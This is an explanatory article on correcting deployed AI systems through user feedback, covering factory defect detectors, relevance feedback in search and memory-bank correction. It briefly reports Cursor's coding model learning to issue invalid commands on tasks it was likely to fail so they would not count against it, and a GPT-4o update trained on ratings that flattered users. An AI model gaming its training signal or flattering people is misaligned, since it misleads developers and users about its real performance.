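# Human feedback during deployment as a way to correct AI systems

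## What does it mean to correct an AI system while it is in use?

A deployed AI system is one that people already rely on in their work. It still makes mistakes, and its users usually notice them before its developers do. Human feedback during deployment means letting users mark outputs as right or wrong and using those marks to change how the system behaves. For example, a search engine might re-rank its results after someone ticks the useful ones, or a chatbot's maker might train the next version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

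Take an invented factory. A camera hangs over a line that makes metal brackets, and software gives every picture a score: the higher the score, the more the bracket looks defective. Brackets that score above a fixed limit, the decision threshold, drop into a tray. An inspector picks them up one at a time and presses one of two buttons, "defect" or "fine". The inspector is an operator, a person who works with a deployed AI system and judges its outputs in the course of that work. (Someone who rates a chatbot's answers is a user.)

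Correcting an AI system while it is in use means changing how it treats later cases. When an inspector presses "fine" on a bracket that the software flagged for a harmless sheen, the bracket goes back to the line, which is ordinary quality control. It becomes correction if it also changes the software so that later brackets with the same sheen aren't flagged. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes the usual routine for circuit boards. Cameras check the soldering, boards that pass move on, and flagged boards go to a manual station, where the operator finds that many have nothing wrong with them. The operator's verdict decides where the board goes next, but unless someone also feeds it back to the inspection software, the same kind of harmless solder joint can set off the same alarm the next day.

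### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the line turns out 10,000 brackets in a day, 100 of them defective, and the camera flags 250.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| Sound | 170 (false positives) | 9,730 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 250, or 32%. Recall is the share of defects that the camera catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.1%, but a camera that flagged nothing would reach 99%. Pfab and Rothering reject accuracy for this reason. They studied a software filter that sits between the camera and the inspector, and required it to remove at least 40% of the false alarms while missing at most 1% of the real defects. The share of real defects missed, called the slip rate, is one minus recall.

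The inspector's button presses give the precision directly, because every flagged bracket gets a verdict. They can't be used to calculate recall, because the 20 missed brackets are shipped to a customer without one. The slip rate in the circuit-board study has the same limitation, because it covers only defects that the cameras had already flagged.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the chance that a random defective case scores above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. If two defective brackets score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the defective bracket scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

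AUROC is also easy to mistake for an error rate. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026), which studies a factory detector much like the bracket camera, treats a benchmark AUROC of 99.6% as equivalent to 200 wrong verdicts per 50,000 images. The true number would depend on the threshold and on the proportion of parts that are defective.

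All these figures require cases with known answers that have not been used for correction. A held-out set is a collection of such cases, kept only to measure the effect of correction.

### The correction channel

A button press changes tomorrow's sorting only if five things happen in order. The system shows a case to a person, the person judges it, the system records the judgement, something in the system changes, and the system then handles differently cases that nobody has judged. This whole path is a correction channel. It can break at any step, and the inspector may well not notice.

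Most of the missed defects drop out at the step of showing the case, because the inspector sees only what the camera flagged. The inspector's marks therefore provide plenty of information about false alarms and almost none about misses, which is a form of selection bias. One remedy is to send people a few unflagged cases too. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that, with some small probability, requests a human label on inputs it would otherwise have let through.

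Correction also depends on the person judging the system's work accurately. The judgement may be explicit feedback, which someone gives on purpose, such as a button press or a thumbs-down, or implicit feedback, which software infers from behaviour, such as clicking a link, rephrasing a request or keeping a suggested line of code. A tired inspector will sometimes press the wrong button. A harder problem to fix is that the person may be unable to see what matters, such as a crack inside the metal. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small language-model assistant every night on the attempts that its users seemed happy with. In one experiment, simulated customers could read the conversation but could not check the database to see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The software interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed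 on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

Leaving examples out of the record can also affect what a system learns. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how programmers react to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded every example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Because discarded examples could not count against the model, it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team now keeps those examples and counts them as failures.

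Sometimes the feedback is sound and fully recorded but the system does not change, and an operator's impression that it is getting better or worse is poor evidence either way. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, deliberately set up such a case. They told some participants that a face detector would update itself from their marks between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. In fact, the detector's outputs were made by hand and were right 80% of the time in every round. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, these participants averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale, slightly on the side of yes. Across the whole experiment, people thought the detector was getting worse, but they thought a text classifier with equally constant accuracy was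 getting better.

The last failure, in which a correction doesn't carry over to new cases, is the hardest to spot. If the software only stores the picture of a bracket that the inspector marked "fine", it will pass that picture next time without judging other brackets any better. Abbas and colleagues therefore corrected their detector on one set of images and scored it on a held-out set. With the basic version of their method, AUROC on the held-out images stayed flat or fell in six of 15 product categories, in the worst case from 0.866 to 0.819. AUROC on the reviewed images rose in all six, so an operator who checked only those images would have concluded that the corrections were working. The marks came from the benchmark's answer key, so human error was not the cause.

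### What a mark can change

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes after deployment. People can still edit much of the system around those weights.

The lightest edit is to a search query. Suppose the inspector searches the picture archive for a certain kind of scratch and ticks the results that show it. The software can shift the query towards the ticked pictures and search again, a method called relevance feedback. The new ranking covers thousands of pictures that nobody ticked, but the effect ends with the search unless someone saves the improved query.

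People can also correct a system in use by adjusting its decision threshold. In a defect detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more defects through. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* applies this approach to a system that looks for inputs unlike its training data. It uses human labels to adjust only the threshold, to keep the false positive rate below a fixed limit. A false positive here is an unfamiliar input that the system accepted as familiar, which corresponds to a missed defect rather than a false alarm. Because a threshold cannot separate two groups whose scores overlap, *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also relearns the scoring function whenever people have identified enough new unfamiliar inputs. This requires an optimisation routine and a stock of familiar data from training.

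Some detectors keep their knowledge of what is normal outside the weights, as a stored set of examples. A frozen network converts each image, or each small patch of it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. A new part's score is its distance from the nearest stored examples. PatchCore, the detector that Abbas and colleagues correct, cuts an image into 784 patches and describes each with 1,536 numbers. When the inspector marks a flagged part as fine, its patches can go into the store, which lowers the score of every later part that resembles it. If the part was actually defective, similar defects will also look more normal, and that single mistake can add up to 784 patches to a store that may have begun with 78 on a new production line.

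People can also correct a language model by changing its instructions, the written text that tells it how to behave. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) turn each finished task into a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which a frozen model can look up during later tasks. The rule can be based on a one-bit verdict (success or failure) or on the full correct sequence of actions. In a test of their own company's memory product on simulated bank customers, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of a model without the memory, and full corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Text is easy to read and edit, but a loosely worded rule is more likely than one stored picture of a bracket to affect cases its writer never thought of.

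Changing the weights is the most invasive option, since it may shift any of the model's behaviours along with the one being fixed. Kongsilp limits the change by freezing the base model and training only a small set of added weights. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues adjust all the weights. In each cycle of about five hours, they gather billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, update the model, and test for regressions before release. By the company's figures, the share of edits that stayed in programmers' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The team calls the signal noisy and says that progress requires large batches.

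### Why not simply retrain?

The inspector on the bracket line has little data. Abbas and colleagues point out that a new line may start with only ten or twenty verified good parts. The engineers who could retrain the detector do not see its errors every day, and in regulated manufacturing a model correction can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and renewed validation. Tablan and colleagues list similar obstacles for language models, including the need for training infrastructure, the risk that new training erases old skills, and the need for a new safety evaluation after every update.

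Most systems stay unchanged after release until they perform badly enough for someone to pay for a new version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" ("fix" meaning "hold still") and argue against it for systems that learn from rewards. They think such a system should never stop learning if it keeps receiving a measure of success after release and the world is too complex for any finite training phase. They grant that a program for a solved game such as checkers has nothing left to learn. Their examples of commercial success are Cursor's code completion, with over 400 million requests a day, and driver matching at the ride-hailing company Lyft, with hundreds of millions of matches a year. These examples make a good argument for firms with that much traffic and the staff to handle it, but are weak support for doing the same on a single production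 line. Even Lyft's engineers, whom Behdin and colleagues quote, found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

Correcting an AI system while it is in use is harder than correcting it before release, because the feedback is scarce, concerns whatever the system happened to produce that day, and may take effect at once without testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests updates to the models behind ChatGPT before release. Developers first train a model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers then test the model with automated evaluations, expert testers and a small number of users before releasing it to the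 public.

Developers can also use ratings from daily use to train the next version of a model. For an April 2025 update of its model GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified this shift, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Late on the Sunday after the release, its engineers first changed the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

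## How does relevance feedback improve a search without retraining?

In relevance feedback, one person marks search results as relevant or not, and the marks change only that search. The system adjusts the query, or the formula that scores results against it, and leaves the model unchanged. If the new results are worse, the searcher can go back to the old ones. By contrast, ChatGPT users' ratings were used to train GPT-4o, which affected everyone who used it.

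### Rocchio's method

Joseph Rocchio devised the classic method of relevance feedback in the 1960s for SMART, an experimental system for searching text. Such systems turn each document and query into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The more a word matters in a document, the larger its number. To score a document, the software multiplies each entry of the query by the matching entry of the document and adds up the products. It then lists the documents from highest score to lowest.

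Once the searcher has marked a few results, Rocchio's method computes a new query:

new query = a × old query + b × mean of the relevant items − c × mean of the irrelevant items

Someone fixes the weights a, b and c beforehand. Suppose a searcher types "jaguar" and wants the animal, in a collection whose vocabulary has only three words: jaguar, cat and car. The query is (1, 0, 0). The searcher ticks one page about cats, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and rejects one about cars, (0.8, 0, 0.6). With a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = 0.15, the first entry of the new query is 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.33. The second is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, and the third is −0.15 × 0.6 = −0.09. Two pages that nobody has judged now change places:

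| Unjudged page | Score with the old query | Score with the new query |
|---|---|---|
| Cat page (0.5, 0.866, 0) | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Car page (0.7, 0, 0.714) | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The search system took the word "cat", which the searcher never typed, from the ticked page and added it to the query. This raised the score of every other page that contains the word. Adding words to a query in this way is called query expansion.

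### Weighting single words

Rocchio's weights are set by trial and error. In 1976 Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones instead derived a weight for each word from probabilities. They compared the odds that a relevant document contains the word with the odds that an irrelevant one does. The word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, and a document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains.

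Nobody knows the true odds, so the formula estimates them from four counts. N is the number of documents in the collection, n the number that contain the word, R the number that the searcher has marked as relevant, and r the number of those that contain the word:

weight = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n − R + r + 0.5) / ((R − r + 0.5)(n − r + 0.5)) ]

The added halves keep the fraction from becoming zero or infinite when, for example, all the marked documents contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 pages, 100 of which contain "whiskers", the word's weight before any marks is 4.6 (using natural logarithms) because the word is rare. If the searcher marks ten pages as relevant and six of them contain it, the weight rises to 5.0. If none of the ten contain it, the weight drops to 1.5. A word that occurs in half of the marked pages and half of all pages gets a weight of zero, since it doesn't help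 distinguish relevant pages from the rest.

The estimate assumes that every page the searcher has not marked is irrelevant. This is nearly true when relevant pages are rare, and it means the searcher doesn't have to mark any pages as irrelevant. BM25, still a common formula for ranking text by the words it contains, grew out of this work.

### Ticks, rejections and no marks at all

In the jaguar example, the tick affected the ranking more than the rejection did. The tick alone would put the cat page ahead, 1.24 to 1.02, while the rejection alone would leave the car page still ahead, 0.55 to 0.44.

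The rejection had a smaller weight than the tick, but a larger one would not make it as useful. With c at 0.75 and no tick, the car page's score falls to −0.04. But suppose the collection also has a page about the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, with 0.7 for "jaguar" and the rest of its weight on a fourth word, "football". That page would score 0.28, above the cat page at 0.20. A tick is more useful because relevant items tend to resemble one another, whereas items can be irrelevant in many ways and a rejection rules out only one of them.

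Software can also do this without any marks from the searcher. In pseudo-relevance feedback, it treats the first few results as if they had been marked relevant and applies the formula. This takes no effort from the searcher and works well if the first results are mostly relevant. They are not in the jaguar example, where the rejected car page has the highest score under the original query, 0.8. The software would therefore use that page as its relevant example. The new query would be (1.6, 0, 0.45), and the unjudged car page's lead over the cat page would grow from 0.20 to 0.64.

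This is called query drift, where the query moves away from what the searcher wanted and towards something the examples happen to share. It can also happen when people mark results honestly, because a relevant item always has properties other than the one that made it relevant.

### The same arithmetic on embeddings

When a page's vector has one entry per word, marking a page about cats as relevant doesn't raise the score of a page that mentions only felines. Embeddings remove that limit because they represent content rather than wording, and a frozen network can compute them in advance for text, pictures and video. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, maps typed phrases and pictures to vectors in the same space, so Rocchio's formula applies unchanged.

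*SeeSaw* (Moll, Favela and colleagues, 2022) tested relevance feedback on four collections of photographs. A program acting as the user typed the name of a category, such as "a wheelchair", used the collection's labels to mark which results were relevant, and stopped after finding ten relevant pictures or viewing 60. Each search was scored by average precision, which is 1 if the first ten pictures are all relevant and falls with every irrelevant picture that comes before a relevant one. In the table, hard searches are those where CLIP scored below 0.5 without feedback.

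| Method | All searches | Hard searches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without feedback | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| New query fitted to the marks alone | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Rocchio's formula | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| SeeSaw | 0.77 | 0.33 |

A method half a century older came within a point of the new one on the full set. Its score may be slightly inflated, since Moll and colleagues chose the weights (b = 0.5, c = 0.25) that gave the best average on these same searches. They also tried c = 0, which ignores rejections, and it did worse, so rejections helped in these searches.

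In the second row of the table, feedback made an average search slightly worse. That method discarded the typed query and learned a new one from the marks. A CLIP vector has 512 entries, so many different vectors will separate a handful of ticked pictures from a handful of rejected ones, and the one the software finds depends largely on which pictures happened to be marked. The sample is also skewed, because it consists of pictures that earlier queries ranked highly. The typed query may be somewhat inaccurate, but it doesn't change with every mark. Rocchio's formula keeps it as the first term. SeeSaw keeps it through a penalty that grows as the new query turns away from the typed one, and adds a second penalty on queries that give very different scores to neighbouring pictures.

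For each of 300 kinds of object, Moll and colleagues used the complete set of correct answers to fit the best query they could. Over the full ranking, the median average precision of these queries was above 0.9, compared with about 0.2 for the typed names. So for most of these objects, a much better query existed than the typed name. Where even the best query did poorly, the relevant pictures were scattered among irrelevant ones. Rocchio's method is weak in such cases because the mean of several scattered groups may fall where there are no relevant pictures.

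Baumgärtner, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) applied relevance feedback to text search in *Incorporating Relevance Feedback for Information-Seeking Retrieval using Few-Shot Document Re-Ranking*. A word-based search first fetches 1,000 documents. Their simplest method scores each one by its similarity to the query plus its similarity to each document the user ticked. For vectors of length 1, this is Rocchio's formula again, with c = 0 and b equal to the number of ticks, so a few ticks outweigh the query.

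The researchers tested feedback without live users, on four collections with existing relevance labels, using two, four or eight relevant examples per query. They measured the ranking with nDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents among the first 20, especially those near the top. The embedding method scored 0.418 on average, below the 0.443 of traditional query expansion with BM25. Merging the two rankings gave 0.469, which suggests that word matching and embeddings find different documents. The best result, 0.497, came from merging BM25 with a re-ranking model that Baumgärtner and colleagues lightly retrained for each query, changing only 0.11% of its weights.

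### What exactly did the searcher mean?

When a user marks a photograph as relevant, the system can't tell which part of it they liked. In *Revisiting Human-in-the-Loop Object Retrieval with Pre-Trained Vision Transformers*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) show that a search with whole-picture embeddings returned roads when it started from a picture of a fire hydrant, and scenes of cooking when it started from a picture of a dog. They address this by having the user draw a box around the object and combining the embedding of the whole picture with embeddings of the patches under the box.

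The embedding network, DINOv2, stays frozen, and the software trains only a small linear classifier, afresh for every search. The classifier starts with one relevant picture and five random ones that are assumed to be irrelevant, then receives ten judgements in each of 25 rounds. Each round shows the pictures the classifier is least certain about, because it learns more from these than from the top results. A program again supplied the judgements and the boxes. On COCO, a collection in which three quarters of the objects fill less than a sixteenth of the picture, mean average precision over the 25 rounds was 0.628 with whole-picture embeddings and 0.732 with the combination. On another collection, Pascal VOC, it was 0.829 and 0.907. Both methods used feedback, so the gain comes from how the pictures are described, and the comparison does not show how much the 250 judgements themselves improved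 the search.

Marking results as relevant doesn't help someone search for one particular video clip they remember, because the only relevant clip is the one they haven't found. PicHunter, a system from the 1990s, instead asked the searcher which of the clips on the screen was closest to the target. Ma and Ngo (2025), in *Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search*, simplify the question by showing two clips side by side and asking which is closer. Every clip in the collection has a probability of being the target. Each answer raises that probability for clips that resemble the chosen clip more than the other, and lowers it for clips that resemble the other more. With their settings, an answer gives a factor of 0.88 to a clip that is 0.1 more similar to the chosen clip than to the other, and a factor of 0.12 to one that is 0.1 less similar.

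People may judge how similar two clips are by clothes, setting or action, and a single embedding will not always match their judgment. Ma and Ngo use three embeddings and train a small model to predict which of them matches a given answer and to discount the others. They tested this on 1.4 million clips, with targets that initially ranked between 10 and 5,000. After seven rounds of five pairs each, the target ranked first in 54.7% of searches, against 49.5% for a version of PicHunter that weighted all three embeddings equally. The searcher was again a program, which answered by a majority vote among the same three embeddings, whereas a real person's sense of what looks similar may match none of them.

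Ma and Ngo also found a clear case of query drift. The query was "a man is walking down the street with a backpack". The chosen clip showed a man with a similar backpack and a dark coat, and the target climbed from rank 244 to rank 62. But other clips with backpacks and dark coats climbed too, including a woman standing in the snow and a man on a bicycle. To counter this, Ma and Ngo discarded every clip that the original query had ranked below 5,000. This raised their success rate to 63.8% and PicHunter's to 62.3%, so keeping the original query helped more than the trained model did. However, the test favored this method because every target had started within the first 5,000, so the cutoff could never remove one.

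All these designs put a person, or a stand-in for one, in the loop. Qdrant, a company that makes a database for embeddings, describes a version of relevance feedback that takes its judgements from a second, usually larger model. That model scores the first few results, and the software forms pairs of a better and a worse one. A new document then gets the score

F = a × score + the sum over all pairs of (confidence^b × c × delta)

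Here "score" is the ordinary similarity to the query. "Confidence" is the gap between the two scores that the second model gave to the pair, for example 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. "Delta" is how much closer the new document is to the better example than to the worse one, for example 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. If either confidence or delta is zero, the pair doesn't change the original ranking. Fitting the three parameters a, b and c takes a few hundred sample queries, and neither model needs retraining.

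The company took the documents that the second model rated above all the initial top results and counted how many moved into the next ten places. For its three best combinations of models, the count rose by between 0% and 39%, depending on the collection. With a weaker search model, the change ranged from −3.9% to +4.6%. These are a vendor's own figures, from re-ranking 100 documents per query. Because the second model both gave the feedback and judged the outcome, they measure how far the search moved towards that model's ratings, which may not match the searcher's own judgment.

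### Results with real people

*ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgments to search for pictures that meet several conditions at once, such as "Hyundai" and "hatchback". For each condition, it has eight small scorers, trained beforehand on frozen embeddings with labels from a vision-language model. It combines their eight scores into one per condition, then multiplies the scores of all conditions, so a picture that clearly fails one condition can't rank high. Human marks change only the weights used to combine the eight scores. An ordinary mark counts eight times as much as a label from the vision-language model, and a confident mark counts 16 times as much.

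The study covered 17 search tasks. Three to five researchers from different fields worked on each task for ten minutes at a time, except for one task where the ranking was already perfect. Lv and colleagues then measured average precision on pictures that were not used in the feedback.

| Procedure | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 83.21% |
| Weights refitted to the model's labels, no human marks | 82.18% |
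| People judge only the top results | 82.80% |
| Model labels pictures that diagnostic filters select | 83.42% |
| People judge pictures chosen with all of the system's tools | 85.18% |

People who judged only the top results made the search worse, and eight of the 17 tasks ended below their starting point. The top results leave out the relevant pictures that the system has wrongly ranked low. To find those, the participants used plots of the scores and maps of similar pictures. In one session, a participant looking for Hyundai hatchbacks saw on the map that the pictures marked so far were concentrated in one region. The participant found more sedans to reject by filtering for borderline scores and looking at the neighbours of marked pictures, and found two SUVs in another region of the map. The 27 marks, made in four rounds, raised average precision from 89.68% to 93.08%.

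Even with all the tools, two tasks got worse. Precision for pictures of someone directing an airplane fell from 84.15% to 79.96%, and for herding a cow from 65.11% to 64.42%. The people were probably not the main cause of the airplane drop, since refitting without any human marks had already lowered precision to 75.87%, and marks on the top results alone lowered it to 69.80%. The gains were also uneven. Precision for BMW sedans rose from 80.50% to 92.84%, while the other 16 tasks gained an average of 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 across all 17. With so few people per task, a gain of that size could partly reflect who did the searching.

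Feedback on a single picture can make a search worse. In a search for sheep being sheared, a participant marked one picture and saw average precision fall from 95.70% to 92.90% on a set of pictures kept aside for checking. The participant undid the update, removed the picture and carried on. Catching the drop was possible only because the system compares rankings of the check pictures before and after every update, which an ordinary search box doesn't do.

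ProbeScout also gets more information from a rejection than Rocchio's method can. A rejected picture has failed at least one condition, but the rejection alone doesn't show which. The software suggests the condition with the weakest score, and the person confirms or corrects it. When a participant rejected a Hyundai SUV, the software suggested the make, and the participant changed that to the body type. Qian, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback*, go further by using whole sentences about how a candidate differs from the person sought, but they had to train the search model to use them.

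Judging pictures takes time, which Moll and colleagues measured in a second experiment with 20 graduate students and 20 paid online workers. Each had six minutes per task to find ten pictures of something. With SeeSaw, they took 2.4 seconds to pass over an irrelevant picture and 4.4 seconds to mark a relevant one and draw a box around the object. In the same interface without feedback, the times were 2.0 and 3.0 seconds. A search that passes over 50 pictures and finds ten would therefore take about 164 seconds with feedback and about 130 without. The feedback would have to spare the searcher about 15 irrelevant pictures to make up the difference.

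Feedback helped much more in the hard searches. Without it, nobody found ten wheelchairs or ten cars with an open door. With it, searchers found wheelchairs much faster, and a few people found all ten cars, though most still ran out of time. In easy searches, where CLIP already put the right pictures first, feedback could slow people down.

### How far the correction reaches

The effect of relevance feedback normally ends with the query or the session, so the next person who types "jaguar" gets cars again. ProbeScout goes somewhat further than most systems because later queries can reuse its scorers for single conditions. On 12 new combinations of conditions, these scorers reached 75.6% average precision, against 49.0% for a plain comparison of embeddings. But the scorers came from the vision-language model's labels. The weights that people tune apply only to the query they were tuned for,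 so the test doesn't show that human corrections carry over to later queries.

It makes sense for a search engine to apply feedback only to the current search, since the next person may well want cars. But a bracket with a harmless sheen is sound no matter who inspects it, so a correction that lasted only until the end of the shift would be of little use. An inspector could save the improved query, but that would also save any drift away from what the inspector meant to find.

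The same calculations help explain why explicit relevance feedback saw little use in web search. It is worthwhile when someone needs many relevant items and the first results are poor, as in legal document review. Most people on the web want one good page and often get it at once. If they don't, typing "jaguar animal" is quicker than judging five results, and its effect is easier to predict. Search companies could also collect clicks from everybody without asking, although people click most on whatever is already at the top. Qdrant writes that "Humans are known to be the laziest at providing feedback" and gives this as a reason for replacing them with a model.

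## Can a few judgements correct a detector that has almost no training data?

Abbas and colleagues correct a defect detector by editing its stored examples of normal parts, so that the corrections last. They report that a detector built from only ten normal images, once corrected, recovers most of the accuracy of one built from the full training set. The gains appeared on images that nobody had reviewed, so the detector did more than memorise the corrections. But a program with access to the correct labels stood in for the human operator, and the detector it corrected was much weaker than the original design.

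### How the detector scores a part

Roth, Pemula and colleagues designed the detector, PatchCore, for factories that have pictures of normal products but few of defective ones (*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, 2021). Its frozen network is already trained on everyday photographs, so setting up the detector only requires filling the memory bank, its store of normal patches. A few hundred pictures give some 200,000 patches, too many to search quickly, so the software keeps a small subset. It repeatedly picks the patch farthest from those already picked, which spreads the subset across the range of normal appearance. In tests by Roth and colleagues, the detector did about as well with 1% of the patches as with all of them.

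The software scores a new part by measuring how far each of its patches lies from the bank and taking the largest distance. If 783 patches lie within 1.0 of the bank and one lies 4.2 away, the part scores 4.2. One scratch, or one harmless sheen that no stored picture shows, is therefore enough to raise an alarm. Roth and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest stored patch, while Abbas and colleagues average the distances to the nearest nine. Abbas and colleagues set the decision threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of known normal images, so the detector flags about one normal image in ten.

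### Correcting a false alarm

In the basic version of the method, pressing "fine" adds all 784 patches of the flagged part to the bank. New patches can only bring the bank closer to a part, so the scores of defective parts fall along with those of sound ones. Suppose a sound part scores 0.50 and a defective one 0.55. If the new patches lower the sound part's score to 0.48 and the defective part's to 0.44, the detector wrongly ranks the sound part as more likely to be defective. This risk is greatest when the bank already covers normal parts well, because their scores have little room to fall.

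Abbas and colleagues limit this harm with a novelty gate, which adds a patch to the bank only if its distance from the nearest stored patch exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the median of these distances for patches from some known normal images, measured before any corrections. The gate added an average of 271 patches per correction for metal nuts but only 65 for tiles, whose bank was already nearly complete.

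### What the corrections achieved

The experiments used MVTec AD, a public benchmark with pictures of 15 products and materials, such as toothbrushes and leather. For each category, Abbas and colleagues put 70% of the test images into a review pool and held out the rest. In each round, a program picked one pool image that the detector had got wrong, supplied the true label and updated the bank. They repeated this with 20 different splits of the images.

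They began with mature banks, built from the full training set, and allowed up to 30 corrections. The table gives the average AUROC on held-out images. It omits five categories whose AUROC started at about 0.99 or higher and hardly changed.

| Category | Before correction | Change without gate | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146 | +0.101 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098 | +0.089 |
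| Zipper | 0.877 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Screw | 0.870 | +0.040 | +0.048 |
| Capsule | 0.940 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Tile | 0.981 | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Cable | 0.926 | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047 | −0.031 |

Without the gate, four categories improved and six stayed flat or got worse. The gate removed nearly all the harm from five of those six, but it made results somewhat worse for toothbrushes and metal nuts. Grid still got worse. The gate admitted 230 patches per correction there, so the corrections did add new material, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that gaps in the bank do not cause the errors on grid.

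Accuracy on the review pool still rose in all six failing categories, because once an image's patches are in the bank, the detector compares that image with a copy of itself. The image's distances drop towards zero and it passes easily, regardless of how well the detector handles other images. Even in the successful toothbrush runs, AUROC reached 1.000 on the pool every time but averaged 0.972 on held-out images.

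The other experiment simulated a new production line. The bank started with 78 patches from ten normal images, the gate was on, and the program could make up to 90 corrections.

| Category | Before correction | After correction | Full training set, uncorrected | Images judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 12 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
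| Transistor | 0.656 | 0.857 | 0.962 | 32 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 0.928 | 77 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |
| Grid | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.866 | 37 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.778 | 0.883 | 0.937 | 38 |

Twelve of the 15 categories improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse. In the 11 categories where the full training set led by more than 0.02, corrections closed a median of 66% of the difference. Results were similar without the gate, which makes sense because a bank of 78 patches has gaps almost everywhere.

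On average, detectors trained on the full training set still scored higher than those given ten samples plus corrections, 0.937 to 0.883. Abbas and colleagues sum up their results as "Ten samples plus corrections outperform hundreds of samples without them", but this held by a clear margin only for metal nuts, which have 220 training images. Ten samples plus corrections also scored higher for toothbrushes, but their full training set has just 60 images. For hazelnut and carpet, the lead was less than 0.003.

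The significance tests are also limited because all 20 divisions reuse the same images. The toothbrush category has only 42 test images, 12 normal and 30 defective. A held-out set contains about four normal brushes and nine defective ones, which makes 36 normal-defective pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.028. The tests show that the gain doesn't depend on how one divides these 42 images, but they can't show that it would hold for new brushes.

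### Why correcting misses achieved nothing

For a missed defect, the method removes patches from the bank instead of adding them. It finds the patch in the missed image that lies farthest from the bank, presumably the defect, and deletes the five stored patches closest to that patch. Similar defects should then score higher.

When the program corrected only misses on toothbrushes, it made 8.8 corrections per run, and the held-out AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.814. Correcting only false alarms produced the full gain of the combined method in every run.

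Part of the reason is that the software often deletes from a part of the bank that had nothing to do with the image's score. It chooses the patch by its distance to the single nearest stored patch, but the score depends on the average distance to nine. When Abbas and colleagues tried to fix this, the AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, close to chance, in a single run scored on the reviewed images. A defect goes unnoticed because it resembles something normal, so deleting the normal patches it resembles also raises the scores of sound parts that match them. The bank holds only 1% of the original patches, so it has no others to take their place.

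They also tried storing confirmed defects in a second bank and scoring each part by whether it was closer to the normal bank or the defect bank. AUROC fell by 0.226 for pills and by 0.299 for screws. The defect bank was built from about 28 images that showed mostly normal surface, so it made large areas of normal appearance look defective. The method can therefore expand what the detector accepts as normal, but it has no working way to teach the detector what a defect looks like.

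### How many images would a real inspector have to judge?

Abbas and colleagues claim that their method needs 43% of the labels of a full review. On toothbrushes with a mature bank, the program judged an average of 12.6 of the roughly 29 images in the review pool. Adding every normal image in the pool gave almost the same accuracy, 0.974 compared with 0.972.

The pool contains about eight normal brushes and 21 defective ones. The 12.6 judgements consisted of 7.6 false alarms and 5.0 misses, so the program added nearly every normal brush in the pool. This was almost inevitable because, with eight normal images, a threshold at the 90th percentile always leaves the highest-scoring one flagged. Correcting that image lowers its score, but the program then recalculates the threshold and flags the next normal brush.

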